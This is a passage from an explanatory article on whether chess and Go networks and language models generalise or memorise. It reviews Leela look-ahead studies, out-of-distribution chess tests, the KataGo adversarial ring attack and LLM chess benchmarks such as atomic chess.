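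4. They measured how far the log odds of the right move, ln(p / (1 − p)), fell.

The rook's move to h4 is the third move, counting each side's turn as one. Replacing the tenth layer's activations on the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares, excluding the first move's landing square and the one the researchers had altered, averaged only 0.55.

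They then found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's landing square back to that of the first move. Setting just one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention connections to zero, the one between these two squares in this head, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. A simple program trained to predict the third move's landing square from the network's activations was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when the network's weights were random.

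This is good evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them, but not that it does so in most positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela solved and the weaker network did not. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. The researchers chose hard puzzles because look-ahead should be easiest to find there, and they do not claim that Leela relies on it everywhere.

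Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, although those of the seventh were faint. He also studied 609 puzzles in which the network did not clearly favour either of two lines of play. Disturbing the third move of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, as one would expect if the network compares the two lines.

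The same attention head handled similar patterns at moves one to three and at moves three to five, so it does not seem tied to a particular point in the sequence. But the effects depended heavily on which squares the moves shared and on whether checkmate was near. Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot show whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

### Finding the move and not playing it

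The network can calculate the right continuation and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read a choice of move from every layer of the same network, as if the later layers did not exist. Playing strength rose from 609 after the first layer to 1670 after the second-to-last and 2268 at the end. But in some puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the winning move first and the final output replaced it. The researchers collected 8,648 difficult examples.

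Researchers repeated the earlier tests on puzzles the network had failed and found that look-ahead worked much as before. The failures came from the last layers, which shifted towards safe moves. A sacrifice was part of the solution in 87.3% of these puzzles, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead of the winning one. When the researchers adjusted the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had failed. The same adjustment raised its score on an ordinary set of puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%, though it also made the network fail 129 puzzles it had previously solved.

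The training method had not rewarded this caution in such positions. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, it put an average of 93.1% of the weight on the winning move. They think these positions most likely never occurred in training, so the network carried over a preference for safety that serves it well in ordinary play. The network reused a pattern where it did not fit, but unlike in the steel-and-feathers mistake, it had also computed the right answer.

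A newer Leela network makes similar near misses. Miłosz and colleagues found that in 71% of the puzzles it failed, the right move was its second choice. Further self-play training moved some of the right moves to first place, but none that the original network had given a probability below about 5%.

### Many small rules

A rival explanation is that game-playing networks combine many narrow rules of thumb. One rule might favour attacking an exposed king, and another might count against leaving a piece undefended. No single rule has to be reliable if the rules together usually lead to a good move.

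Several networks show evidence of such rules. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) developed a method for finding neurons that encode rules in a network trained on the board game Othello. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) cites a study reporting that one attention head suppresses aimless knight moves in Maia-3, a network that predicts human chess moves.

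*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of structure in another Leela network, BT4. The paper splits BT4's calculations into many small features, each active only on certain squares. Some simply mark a pawn, while others mark squares that an enemy rook defends, or squares from which the queen could give checkmate.

In one position, White can give checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture. When the researchers removed White's pawn from g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. A program that checked every move for mate would have found it with or without the pawn. The network had apparently given weight to defensive considerations that were irrelevant.

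But the features were also relevant to the position. The queen can capture on h7 safely because a bishop protects that square and Black's rook does not. When Lin and colleagues copied onto h7 the activity that marks a square as defended by the rook, the network's probability for the checkmate fell from 28.8% to 9.3%. Strongly suppressing the features that carry the bishop's influence to h7 reduced it to 0.7%. Together, these rules of thumb therefore represented why the move wins, even though the final weighting was poor.

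Across many positions, the features that mattered most to the two most likely moves overlapped by only about 7% on average, so the network seems to assess candidate moves in parallel and largely separately. Lin and colleagues also recovered the look-ahead that earlier work had found, so evidence for many small rules is compatible with look-ahead. A signal from a future square may be one contribution to a move's total, decisive in some positions and outweighed in others. It is still unclear how often such a signal decides an ordinary move, because the look-ahead experiments used positions chosen for their difficulty.

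### Why this can still be local generalisation

Lookup cannot account for these networks' play. Ruoss and colleagues go further and argue that large transformers are a technique for approximating algorithms in general, rather than "mere" statistical pattern recognisers. The networks' scores alone do not establish this, because different procedures can produce the same moves. The experiments on Leela support the idea better, but Leela is a different network. Jenner and colleagues say only that DeepMind's network, which is similar in design and strength, may also have learned look-ahead.

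Even if the network has generalised to new positions, the generalisation may still be local. The training games were played on Lichess in February 2023 and the test games in March 2023. The puzzles also come from games between people on the site. The positions are new, but the rules, the usual starting position, the popular openings and the players' habits are the same. In Chollet's terms, this variation is a known unknown.

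It is harder to tell whether the training data cover that variation densely, because the overlap figures count only exact matches. They don't measure how many test positions were nearly identical to one in the training set. As in Go, nearly identical positions can need different moves, so the network has to learn useful features, such as pinned pieces and exposed kings, and combine them correctly on a new board.

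This seems to contradict Chollet's claim that deep networks cannot recombine what they know at test time. However, the network is recombining parts of a single game, and those parts appeared millions of times in its training data. Ruoss and colleagues tried a harder test with Chess960, which keeps the rules almost unchanged but shuffles the starting positions of the back-rank pieces, and their smallest network played much worse.

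## What happens when chess leaves the training data?

That network, with 9 million weights, had a blitz rating of 2054 on Lichess, earned almost entirely against other programs. Its Chess960 rating, also earned against programs, was 1539. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that the change to Chess960 was too great for their models to handle. If the two ratings were on the same scale, a 515-point gap would mean an expected score of about 95% for the higher-rated player.

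But Lichess rates each variant separately, and a different set of opponents can shift a rating by hundreds of points, as the largest network's two blitz ratings showed. Ruoss and colleagues also tested only the smallest of their three networks on Chess960, and a larger one might have coped better. The small network may also have lost some games because of castling. The king always castled from the same square in its training games, but in Chess960 it can start on several others.

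Ruoss and colleagues doubt that the network had memorised many openings. They had removed duplicate positions, so even the most common openings came up only a handful of times in training. If they are right, a real drop would have to come from losing something more general than the use of memorised openings. The network may have become worse at following the rules, at tactics (short forced sequences that win material or give checkmate) or at long-term judgement, such as where to place the pieces when nothing is forced. It could lose one of these abilities without losing the others, so it helps to test them separately.

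### Boards with the wrong pieces

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of 270 million weights on the DeepMind team's positions. Their network picks a move directly from a list of 1,968, whereas DeepMind's grades legal moves that a program supplies. The new network can output an illegal move, so its moves can be tested for legality.

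They also removed all positions that can arise only after a pawn has reached the far side of the board and become another piece. Some of these have more pieces of one type than a player starts with, such as three white queens. Others have one player with two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions made up only 0.43% of the data.

The first tests used the two removed types. Mészáros and colleagues added Chess960 and a variant called Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every pawn. To find where the network would fail, they also built boards on which White has 3 to 15 knights and up to four rooks, while Black has only a king.

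The legality score was the share of positions in which the network's next move obeyed the rules. The quality measure was whether the move was among the best few according to Stockfish 17.

| Positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% |
| Puzzles of the removed types | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% |
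| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
| Boards with 3 to 15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

### The rules carry over

A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a network picking at random from the list of 1,968 moves would make a legal one about 1.5% of the time. The trained network made a legal move 90% of the time even with many knights on the board. In the 1,000 unfamiliar puzzles it made four illegal moves, all with pinned pieces, which have to stay where they are to shield their own king. A pinned piece was on the board in 342 cases, so the network usually handled pins correctly. In one of the four failures, it tried to give checkmate with a pinned queen.

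Mészáros and colleagues call this ability rule extrapolation. The network had trained on no positions of these types, so it was generalising beyond its training distribution. One would expect this from a network that learns each piece's moves separately. How a knight moves does not depend on how many queens there are, so a network that has learned each piece's moves from half a billion ordinary positions can apply them to an unusual mix of pieces. Pins are harder because the network has to consider several pieces together.

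Small error rates add up over a whole game. The network's moves were legal 99.92% of the time in ordinary tournament games, 99.36% in Chess960 and 95.96% in Horde. If errors were independent and the network made 40 moves per game, it would attempt at least one illegal move in about 3% of ordinary games, 23% of Chess960 games and 81% of Horde games.

The network learned the rules in a definite order. In Mészáros and colleagues' example puzzle, it first learned to move only its own side's pieces. Across the puzzle sets, it learned to name a legal move on ordinary boards and then on unfamiliar ones. Later it put nearly all of its probability on legal moves, again on ordinary boards first. Most of this happened in the first million of 10 million training steps.

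They think the early preference for its own pieces suggests an emerging "compositional understanding" of chess, in which the network builds its response to a new case out of known parts. That preference seems weak evidence, because every training example moves one of the player's own pieces, so any system that learns the most common regularities first would start with it. The legal moves on boards with extra queens are better evidence.

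### Tactics mostly carry over

To solve a puzzle, the network had to find every move of the solution. It solved 58.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 54.7% of the unfamiliar ones. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, a difference of four points could be due to chance. The solutions to the unfamiliar puzzles were slightly shorter on average, which may have made those puzzles easier.

However, this was a mild test of tactics, because the puzzles came from Lichess games, like the training positions, and an extra queen attacks along the same lines as any other queen. A fork or a back-rank checkmate works the same way whether or not one of the pieces used to be a pawn. The result suggests that the network had learned tactical patterns that do not depend on the usual set of pieces, but not that it could find new kinds of tactics.

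Its agreement with Stockfish fell much further in game positions with extra pieces, from 56.3% to 30.5%. Mészáros and colleagues point out that Lichess chooses puzzles in which every move except the solution is considerably worse, so a good player and Stockfish should agree. In a game position, several moves may be good. A player with three queens, or with 15 knights against a bare king, can probably win in many ways, and choosing a different one from Stockfish may do no harm. Centipawn loss would have been more informative here because it separates harmless differences from real mistakes.

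The Chess960 starting positions need a different correction. A player has at most 20 legal first moves, and neither Stockfish nor the network often moves a pawn by just one square, which leaves about 12 likely moves. The network chose one of Stockfish's top ten moves 88.8% of the time, but picking at random from those 12 would give 83%. It chose one of the top three 52.2% of the time, which is more impressive because random picking would give 25%.

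The network opened by moving the pawn on the c-file or d-file two squares in 695 of the 959 shuffled positions, or 72%. Stockfish made one of those two moves in 28% and spread its choices much more evenly over the other pawns. Both moves are standard in ordinary chess, where the same pieces always start behind those pawns. The network seems to have kept playing them largely regardless of which pieces now stood there.

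### Whole games get worse

Mészáros and colleagues measured the network's strength over whole games in both ordinary chess and Chess960. In each, it faced Stockfish at its five lowest skill levels, which add noise to the search, and played 100 games against each level. The network scored 61% in ordinary chess, finishing third of the six players, and 36% in Chess960, finishing fifth. Its rating relative to each Stockfish level was roughly 225 to 250 points lower in Chess960.

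This is a better measurement than the drop of 515 on Lichess because the opponents stayed the same. It also shows that the loss of memorised openings cannot be the whole explanation. Full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves of each Chess960 game for both sides, to vary the games, so the network lost strength in positions where nobody would expect it to have memorised the moves. Many pieces would have left their odd starting squares by then, so the network might have done even worse if it had played the opening itself.

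Stockfish has an advantage in unfamiliar positions because it searches. It can try moves and replies to discover that a bishop is stuck in a corner, while a network without search has to detect this in a single pass. Stockfish evaluates positions partly with a trained network, so the shuffle could affect it too, but search can correct some of the errors.

On Lichess, the network's ratings in the two games were nearly equal, at 1550 in ordinary bullet chess, which is faster than blitz, and 1571 in Chess960. It was rated higher than 48.5% of bullet players and 42.9% of Chess960 players. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people, unlike Stockfish, also depend on memorised openings and familiar patterns, so shuffling the starting position weakens both the network and its human opponents.

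That is plausible, but these ratings are poor evidence for it. The network played people in only 14% of its ordinary bullet games and 57% of its Chess960 games. Its opponents' average rating was 1572 in bullet and 2041 in Chess960. A player rated 1571 should score about 6% against opponents rated 2041, yet the network scored 30%. Presumably, either its opponents ranged from weak players to very strong programs, or its rating had not settled after 100 games.

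In Horde the network finished last, behind five levels of Fairy-Stockfish, a version of the engine for chess variants. It won 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black. It did better as Black even though Black has the unfamiliar aim of capturing 36 pawns, but Black also has a slight advantage in this variant. Mészáros and colleagues write that the network learns as Black that capturing is good. Its weights do not change during play, so it more likely learned to capture from ordinary chess, and this happens to suit Black's aim in Horde. On Lichess its Horde rating was higher than that of only 8.4% of players.

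The description of these findings changed between versions. The October 2025 preprint had "compositionality" in its title, and its abstract led with the network's success at following the rules. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning is titled *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*. Its abstract still describes the rule-following as robust, but adds that the network's "strategic reasoning is more limited". The preprint also included this limitation further down, so the change is one of emphasis. The later wording fits the tournament results better.

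### Does the network still recognise a good knight?

Weak play in a whole game could come from poor tactics or poor judgement. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for judgement inside DeepMind's largest network. They chose six strategic ideas that human players use, including control of the centre and knight outposts, which are advanced squares where enemy pawns cannot easily drive a knight away. For each idea, they trained probes on ordinary positions. Probes are simple programs that use the network's activations to predict whether the idea applies to a position. They then tested the probes on 240 Chess960 positions that strong players had labelled.

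The most accurate type of probe recognised knight outposts 83.6% of the time in ordinary chess and 72.4% in Chess960. For centre control, its accuracy fell from 77.2% to 72.9%. The abstract reports a drop of 10–20% across all methods and attributes it to memorised patterns. The drops in the detailed results are smaller, ranging from 1 to 12 percentage points over the six ideas and three types of probe and averaging 7.6.

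Even that drop may not come entirely from the network. A probe trained on ordinary positions can pick up clues that accompany an outpost only in ordinary chess, such as the usual position of the castled king. It would then do worse at Chess960 even if the network represented outposts equally well in both games. Lomasov and colleagues also trained probes on Chess960 positions alone, which should remove this problem, and for several ideas those probes did worse still. They suggest that such positions are inherently harder for the network. But they had only 40 positions for each idea, which could also explain the result.

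The probes were most accurate in the network's early layers, at 80–85% for the clearest ideas, and their accuracy typically fell to 50–65% by the fifteenth layer. So the network may not use these ideas in their human form when it chooses a move. Much of the information about them survives the shuffle, but the study didn't test whether the network plays well because of it.

Judgement that is sound in ordinary chess will sometimes be wrong under other rules, so not all of it should carry over. In *EngineLab*, Gu and Yuan gave chess-playing agents different weightings of 11 strategic features and had them compete under seven variants of the rules. Six of the features helped under some rules and hurt under others, and the most important feature differed in five of the seven variants. Chess960 is a smaller change because only the starting position and castling differ. Horde removes one king, so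 a player has to work out again what matters.

### The ring that beats Go programs

A network can also fail when a game's rules and starting position are unchanged. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and they capture a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a network with search and learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent, or adversary, solely to beat one fixed copy of KataGo.

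The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million. Yet the adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, which it then surrounds and captures. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't detect the danger until one move before the capture.

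The weakness extended beyond one sequence of moves. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer. The expert also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start. With that lead, a human professional would almost never lose. The adversary also beat two other superhuman programs in a few per cent of games, although it had trained only against KataGo.

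Large rings of stones rarely form in games between strong players, so few would have appeared in KataGo's self-play. Its developer suggested that the network had learned a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which stops working for larger groups. For instance, a calculation that passes totals from each stone to the next would be right about nearly every group in training, but on a ring it might go all the way round and count the same empty points twice.

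If a shortage of examples caused the weakness, adding examples should repair it. KataGo's developer tried this from December 2022, starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions with rings, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program, and it won 47% of games with a slightly different ring.

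Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

- Against the KataGo of May 2024, which had far more practice with rings, a new adversary won 56% of games even though KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
- They put another copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. The last adversary still won 42% of games at the same level of search.
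- They replaced the network's sliding filters with a transformer, in case the filters were to blame for the local calculation. An adversary beat the new program in 78% of games, again with a ring.

After each of the nine rounds, KataGo could nearly always beat the adversary it had just trained against, and all the earlier ones too. The next adversary changed the size or position of the ring, or the stones inside it. People find these differences subtle and no version much harder to defend against than another, but KataGo needed separate training for each. This is close to what Chollet's account predicts, which is that each round of training fixes only positions similar to its examples.

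But the defences did help. An adversary trained separately against the final program won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and they think training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. They suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability, because a program playing against itself never exposes a weakness that both sides share.

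Another adversary found a weakness that did not involve a ring of stones. It set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones as if it could capture one in return, although a rule against repeating an earlier board position made that capture illegal. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network's input marks the moves that the rule forbids. The program could therefore obey the rule and still fail to take it into account a few moves ahead. Something similar may be true of the chess networks, which make legal moves on strange boards more reliably than they make good moves.

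### What would be a fair human comparison?

People also lose part of their skill when familiar patterns disappear. William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973) showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master did far better than weaker players when the position came from a real game, but not when the pieces were placed at random. Later studies found that experts keep a small advantage on random boards. So human expertise also depends on stored patterns, and a network's drop in strength on odd boards doesn't by itself show that it lacks something people have. However, the experiment tested memory, and a master who can't remember a random position may still find a good move in it while looking at the board.

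Human results at Chess960 suggest that much of the skill carries over. Wesley So won the first official world championship in 2019 by beating Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion at ordinary chess, and Hikaru Nakamura won the next one in 2022. All three were already among the world's best players at the ordinary game. But a championship only ranks its players against one another, so the same people could still win if the shuffle made all of them play 200 rating points worse.

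The comparison also has to match how the players choose their moves. A grandmaster playing Chess960 can spend minutes examining lines, so Stockfish or Leela with search is the closer counterpart. A network that answers in a single pass is more like a grandmaster who has to move at a glance. The most useful test would have the same people play standard chess and Chess960 at several speeds, have the networks play both with and without search, and compare how much each player's average centipawn loss rises in Chess960. If it rose as much for people moving at a glance as for a network without search, the network's weaker play at Chess960 would look like an ordinary result of relying on patterns.

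For Go, the comparison is unequal in a different way, because Wang and colleagues' adversary used more than 2,000 GPU-days to practise against copies of KataGo that did not learn from their defeats. Nobody can make a human champion play under those conditions, so it is unknown what weaknesses such a search would find in one. However, novices can learn to defend against the ring from a short explanation, and a person who loses to it once can watch for it in the next game. KataGo's weights do not change until its developers retrain it.

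## Do language models recall chess or work it out?

Language models train on text that includes chess books, forum posts and game records, but the companies behind the leading models don't publish what their training data contains. Researchers therefore can't remove certain positions before training, as Mészáros and colleagues did with their chess network. They can instead test a model on an unfamiliar version of the same task. Its performance should change little if it works its answers out from the rules, but drop if it relies on habits that fit the common version.

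In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues applied this method to 11 tasks. For example, they asked models to add in base 9 and to use a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. In the chess task, a model had to judge whether a four-move opening was legal, first from the usual starting position and then with the knights and bishops swapped. After the swap, the familiar knight move to f3 is illegal as an opening move, because White's knights start on c1 and f1 and neither can reach f3 in one move.

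A model might fail such a test because it ignored the unusual instructions, so Wu and colleagues added an easier question about each changed condition, such as where the knights and bishops now start. The models they tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4, did better than guessing on most of the altered tasks, but much worse than on the ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions.

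### Three degrees of familiarity

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, sorted positions by how much relevant training material probably exists. They built three groups of 500:

- The familiar positions come from standard openings. Each occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players, so books and websites have probably covered it too.
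- The intermediate positions come from ten random legal moves by each side. None is in the database, but they still look somewhat like openings.
- For the unfamiliar positions, a program scattered the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side over random squares.

This approach needs no access to the models' training data because it uses frequency in the database as a proxy for frequency in the training text. The proxy is crude, but a model is very unlikely to have trained on any particular board of scattered pieces.

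Each model received a position as a line of text and had to reply with one move and a short justification. Stockfish measured how many centipawns each move lost, capped at 1,000, and illegal moves counted as the full 1,000. The researchers tested the GPT models in September and October 2025 and the other two in March 2026.

| Model | Illegal moves: familiar | Intermediate | Unfamiliar | Average loss: familiar | Intermediate | Unfamiliar |
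|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% | 648 | 893 | 989 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% | 175 | 514 | 849 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% | 56 | 441 | 838 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% | 9 | 70 | 287 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended reasoning off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% | 35 | 434 | 830 |

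The GPT rows use moves written as a pair of squares, such as e2e4, and the other two rows use standard chess notation. The GPT models showed the same overall pattern in both notations.

Pleiss and colleagues compared the models with a program that plays random legal moves and with Leela Chess Zero, which had two seconds to search each position. In familiar positions, GPT-5's legal moves with minimal reasoning lost about a quarter as many centipawns as random ones. In unfamiliar positions, the legal moves of the three GPT models were no better than random, except when GPT-5 was allowed more reasoning. Leela made no illegal moves, and its average loss in the three groups of positions ranged from 4 to 54 centipawns.

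The results are consistent with models that recall openings and cannot calculate, but Pleiss and colleagues warn that the unfamiliar positions may also be tactically harder. The groups differ in material, pawn structure and number of legal moves as well as familiarity, and no people played the same positions for comparison. Leela's results suggest that this caveat matters. Its loss was about 14 times as high in its worst group as in its best, close to the sixteenfold difference between unfamiliar and familiar positions for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The comparison shows that a steep rise in loss is not unique to language models, but it doesn't separate difficulty from novelty, because Leela learned from its own games and scattered boards are unfamiliar to it too.

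Pleiss and colleagues put more weight on the illegal moves, because the rules are the same in every position. However, the player to move is in check in 54% of the unfamiliar positions and only 0.4% of the familiar ones, and a check makes most otherwise normal moves illegal. Depending on the model, 57% to 97% of the illegal moves in the unfamiliar group came in positions with a check. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made an illegal move in 21.9% of the unfamiliar positions with a check and 0.9% of those without one.

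Checks don't fully explain the illegal moves, because GPT-4o's rate still rose from 32.7% in intermediate positions to 51.7% in unfamiliar ones when positions with checks were excluded. Claude's 72% is partly due to format, because 40% of its answers in that group hit a length limit after it began writing out its reasoning, which the instructions did not allow. Without those answers, the figure is 54.3%. By contrast, the specialised network in *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers* consistently made legal moves on unfamiliar boards, although it was tested on different boards.

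### Does written reasoning help less on unfamiliar boards?

Moderate reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss by 77% in familiar positions, 85% in intermediate ones and 65% in unfamiliar ones. The model used far more tokens in less familiar positions, with about 3,400 per familiar position, 11,800 per intermediate one and 17,000 per unfamiliar one. Pleiss and colleagues divided the reductions in loss by the token counts and found that the improvement per 1,000 tokens was 22.5% in familiar positions, 7.2% in intermediate ones and 3.8% in unfamiliar ones. They interpret this as a sign that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation.

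That conclusion is too strong, because the measure favours familiar positions. A loss cannot fall by more than 100%, so even perfect play in the unfamiliar positions would have improved the loss by only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens. Measured in centipawns, the result is reversed. Reasoning reduced the loss by about 32 centipawns per 1,000 tokens in unfamiliar positions and by about 12 in familiar ones, where the loss was already small.

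Even after writing 17,000 tokens, GPT-5 lost nearly 300 centipawns per move on scattered boards, roughly the value of a knight or bishop, so its reasoning was far from reliable there. In the intermediate group, however, it made no illegal moves in 500 positions that were missing from the database and lost only 70 centipawns per move on average, which looking up stored positions can't explain.

### One position under two sets of rules

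Changing the rules while keeping the position avoids having to compare different boards. In atomic chess, a capture sets off an explosion that removes the capturing piece, the captured piece and any other pieces except pawns on the eight surrounding squares. A player who blows up the enemy king wins immediately.

Suppose White has a king on g1, a queen on d3 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on d6 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. It is White's turn, and the queen can capture either the rook or the pawn on h7.

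| White's move | Standard chess | Atomic chess |
|---|---|---|
| Queen takes rook on d6 | Nothing can recapture, and White is a queen ahead | The queen and rook both vanish, leaving each side a king and three pawns |
| Queen takes pawn on h7 | Black's king takes the queen | The explosion reaches the king on g8, and White wins |

A player who works out the consequences will take the rook in standard chess and the pawn in atomic chess, while a player who reuses familiar patterns will take the rook in both. Taking the rook in atomic chess misses an immediate win, even though capturing undefended pieces is a good habit that fits nearly every game in a model's training data.

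*Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* (Co and Konuganti, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, released in February and March 2026, on 200 positions from Lichess, half from standard games and half from atomic games. Each model chose a move in every position under both sets of rules. On average, the moves lost 2.1 to 4.6 times as much winning chance under atomic rules as under standard ones.

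Co and Konuganti kept only positions where the best standard move is a severe blunder in atomic chess. Many positions have a move that is good under both sets of rules, such as advancing a pawn that nothing can stop from becoming a queen, so a model could ignore the explosions and still choose a good move. When they compared unfiltered positions, the effect was not visible. *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization* therefore describes the filtered score as worst-case performance, so it does not estimate how much worse the models would play in a typical game of atomic chess.

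However, the models must have been using the explanation of the rule rather than simply playing standard chess, because performance collapsed when Co and Konuganti removed it. More reasoning also reduced the losses under atomic rules but did not close the gap.

Some of the gap may come from the rules of atomic chess, where one careless move near a king can end the game immediately. Play of the same quality could therefore lose more winning chance than in standard chess. Scoring random moves under both sets of rules would give a rough correction. Measuring how much winning chance strong chess players lose when they first try atomic chess would also help, since they too bring habits from the standard game.

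The written reasoning contains a more specific failure that Co and Konuganti call unpropagated refutation, in which a model correctly works out that the explosion makes a move bad but plays it anyway. In the example above, it would write that taking the rook destroys its own queen, then take the rook. *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess* adds that the models' instructions included the rule word for word, so ignorance of the rule can't explain the failure.

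This finding comes from reading individual examples, so it shows that the failure recurs but not how often. Sandmann and colleagues found something similar in a Leela network, where an earlier layer sometimes ranked the winning move first but the final output replaced it. In both cases the system had calculated something correctly, and a competing preference seems to have decided the move. Asking whether the model recalls or reasons is too simple for such a case, because it did both and then played the recalled move.

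### What puzzle scores measure

Developers often cite puzzle scores as evidence that a language model understands chess. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, tested this by training three very small language models, called KinGPT, only on positions paired with their best moves. Each model has 25 million weights. The first trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions from Lichess, the second on 54,681 positions from games that Stockfish played against weakened versions of itself, and the third on both sets. Tang then compared them with ChessGPT, a model with 3 billion weights trained on chess games, puzzles and websites, on 300 new puzzles that required checkmate in one, two or three moves.

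| Model | Whole puzzles solved | Positions with the right move | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| KinGPT, puzzles | 71.9% | 81.7% | 98.5% |
| KinGPT, self-play games | 2.1% | 2.2% | 28.3% |
| KinGPT, both | 74.5% | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| ChessGPT-Base | 16.1% | 27.9% | 83.7% |

On a wider range of puzzles, the KinGPT model trained on both sets found 70.3% of the first moves. C1-4B, a model with 4 billion weights that explains its moves, found about half, though on a different sample of puzzles.

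Tang concludes that pattern matching largely explains the high scores of chess-trained language models, but the experiment supports only the narrower claim that a high puzzle score doesn't require any broader ability. It doesn't establish how the larger models choose their moves. KinGPT's own success is local generalisation. Tang removed the test positions from its training data, which rules out lookup, but the training and test puzzles come from the same collection.

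A shortage of examples could explain much of the self-play model's collapse, whatever kind of positions it trained on. It had about 244 times fewer positions than the puzzle model. It trained on 25 billion characters of text, or about 457,000 for each position. Writing down a position and a move takes fewer than 100 characters, so the model must have gone through the same material thousands of times. Ruoss and colleagues found that their networks overfitted on 10,000 games, and this model had 1,050 games. Tang accepts that the result doesn't count directly against other models trained on far more game positions.

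*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) gives better evidence that puzzle skill may not carry over to whole games. C1-4B, which was trained on puzzles, lost all 32 full games it played against engines of various strengths. In ordinary positions from human games, it avoided a serious mistake only 38.8% of the time.

Tang also found that small changes in the wording of a prompt could greatly affect how often a model gave legal moves. Adding a sentence that stated the number of moves to checkmate raised the share of legal moves from 5.5% to 20.0% for OpenLLaMA, a general language model, but lowered it from 19.3% to 3.1% for RedPajama, another general model trained on the same collection of text. The added sentence does not change which moves are legal, so it should not have affected a model that was applying the rules.

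In another test, a program checked RedPajama's answers, told the model what was wrong and listed other legal moves. With up to ten attempts, the model found the right move in 21.2% of positions, up from 1.2% with one attempt. This feedback may be useful in practice, but the improvement isn't evidence that the model was working out the moves, because ten different random guesses from a list of 40 legal moves would include a single best move 25% of the time.

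### Newer models

Results like these go out of date quickly. *ChessArena* (Liu, 2026) reported that none of 13 language models could beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateur players. On 15 November 2026, the online leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* listed Maia-1100 at 1628 and more than a dozen language models above it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was the highest of these at 2243, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 1996 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 1867. Some of these ratings are uncertain by a couple of hundred points because Gemini had played only 13 games and Claude 11. At least 98% of the three models' first attempts at a move were legal.

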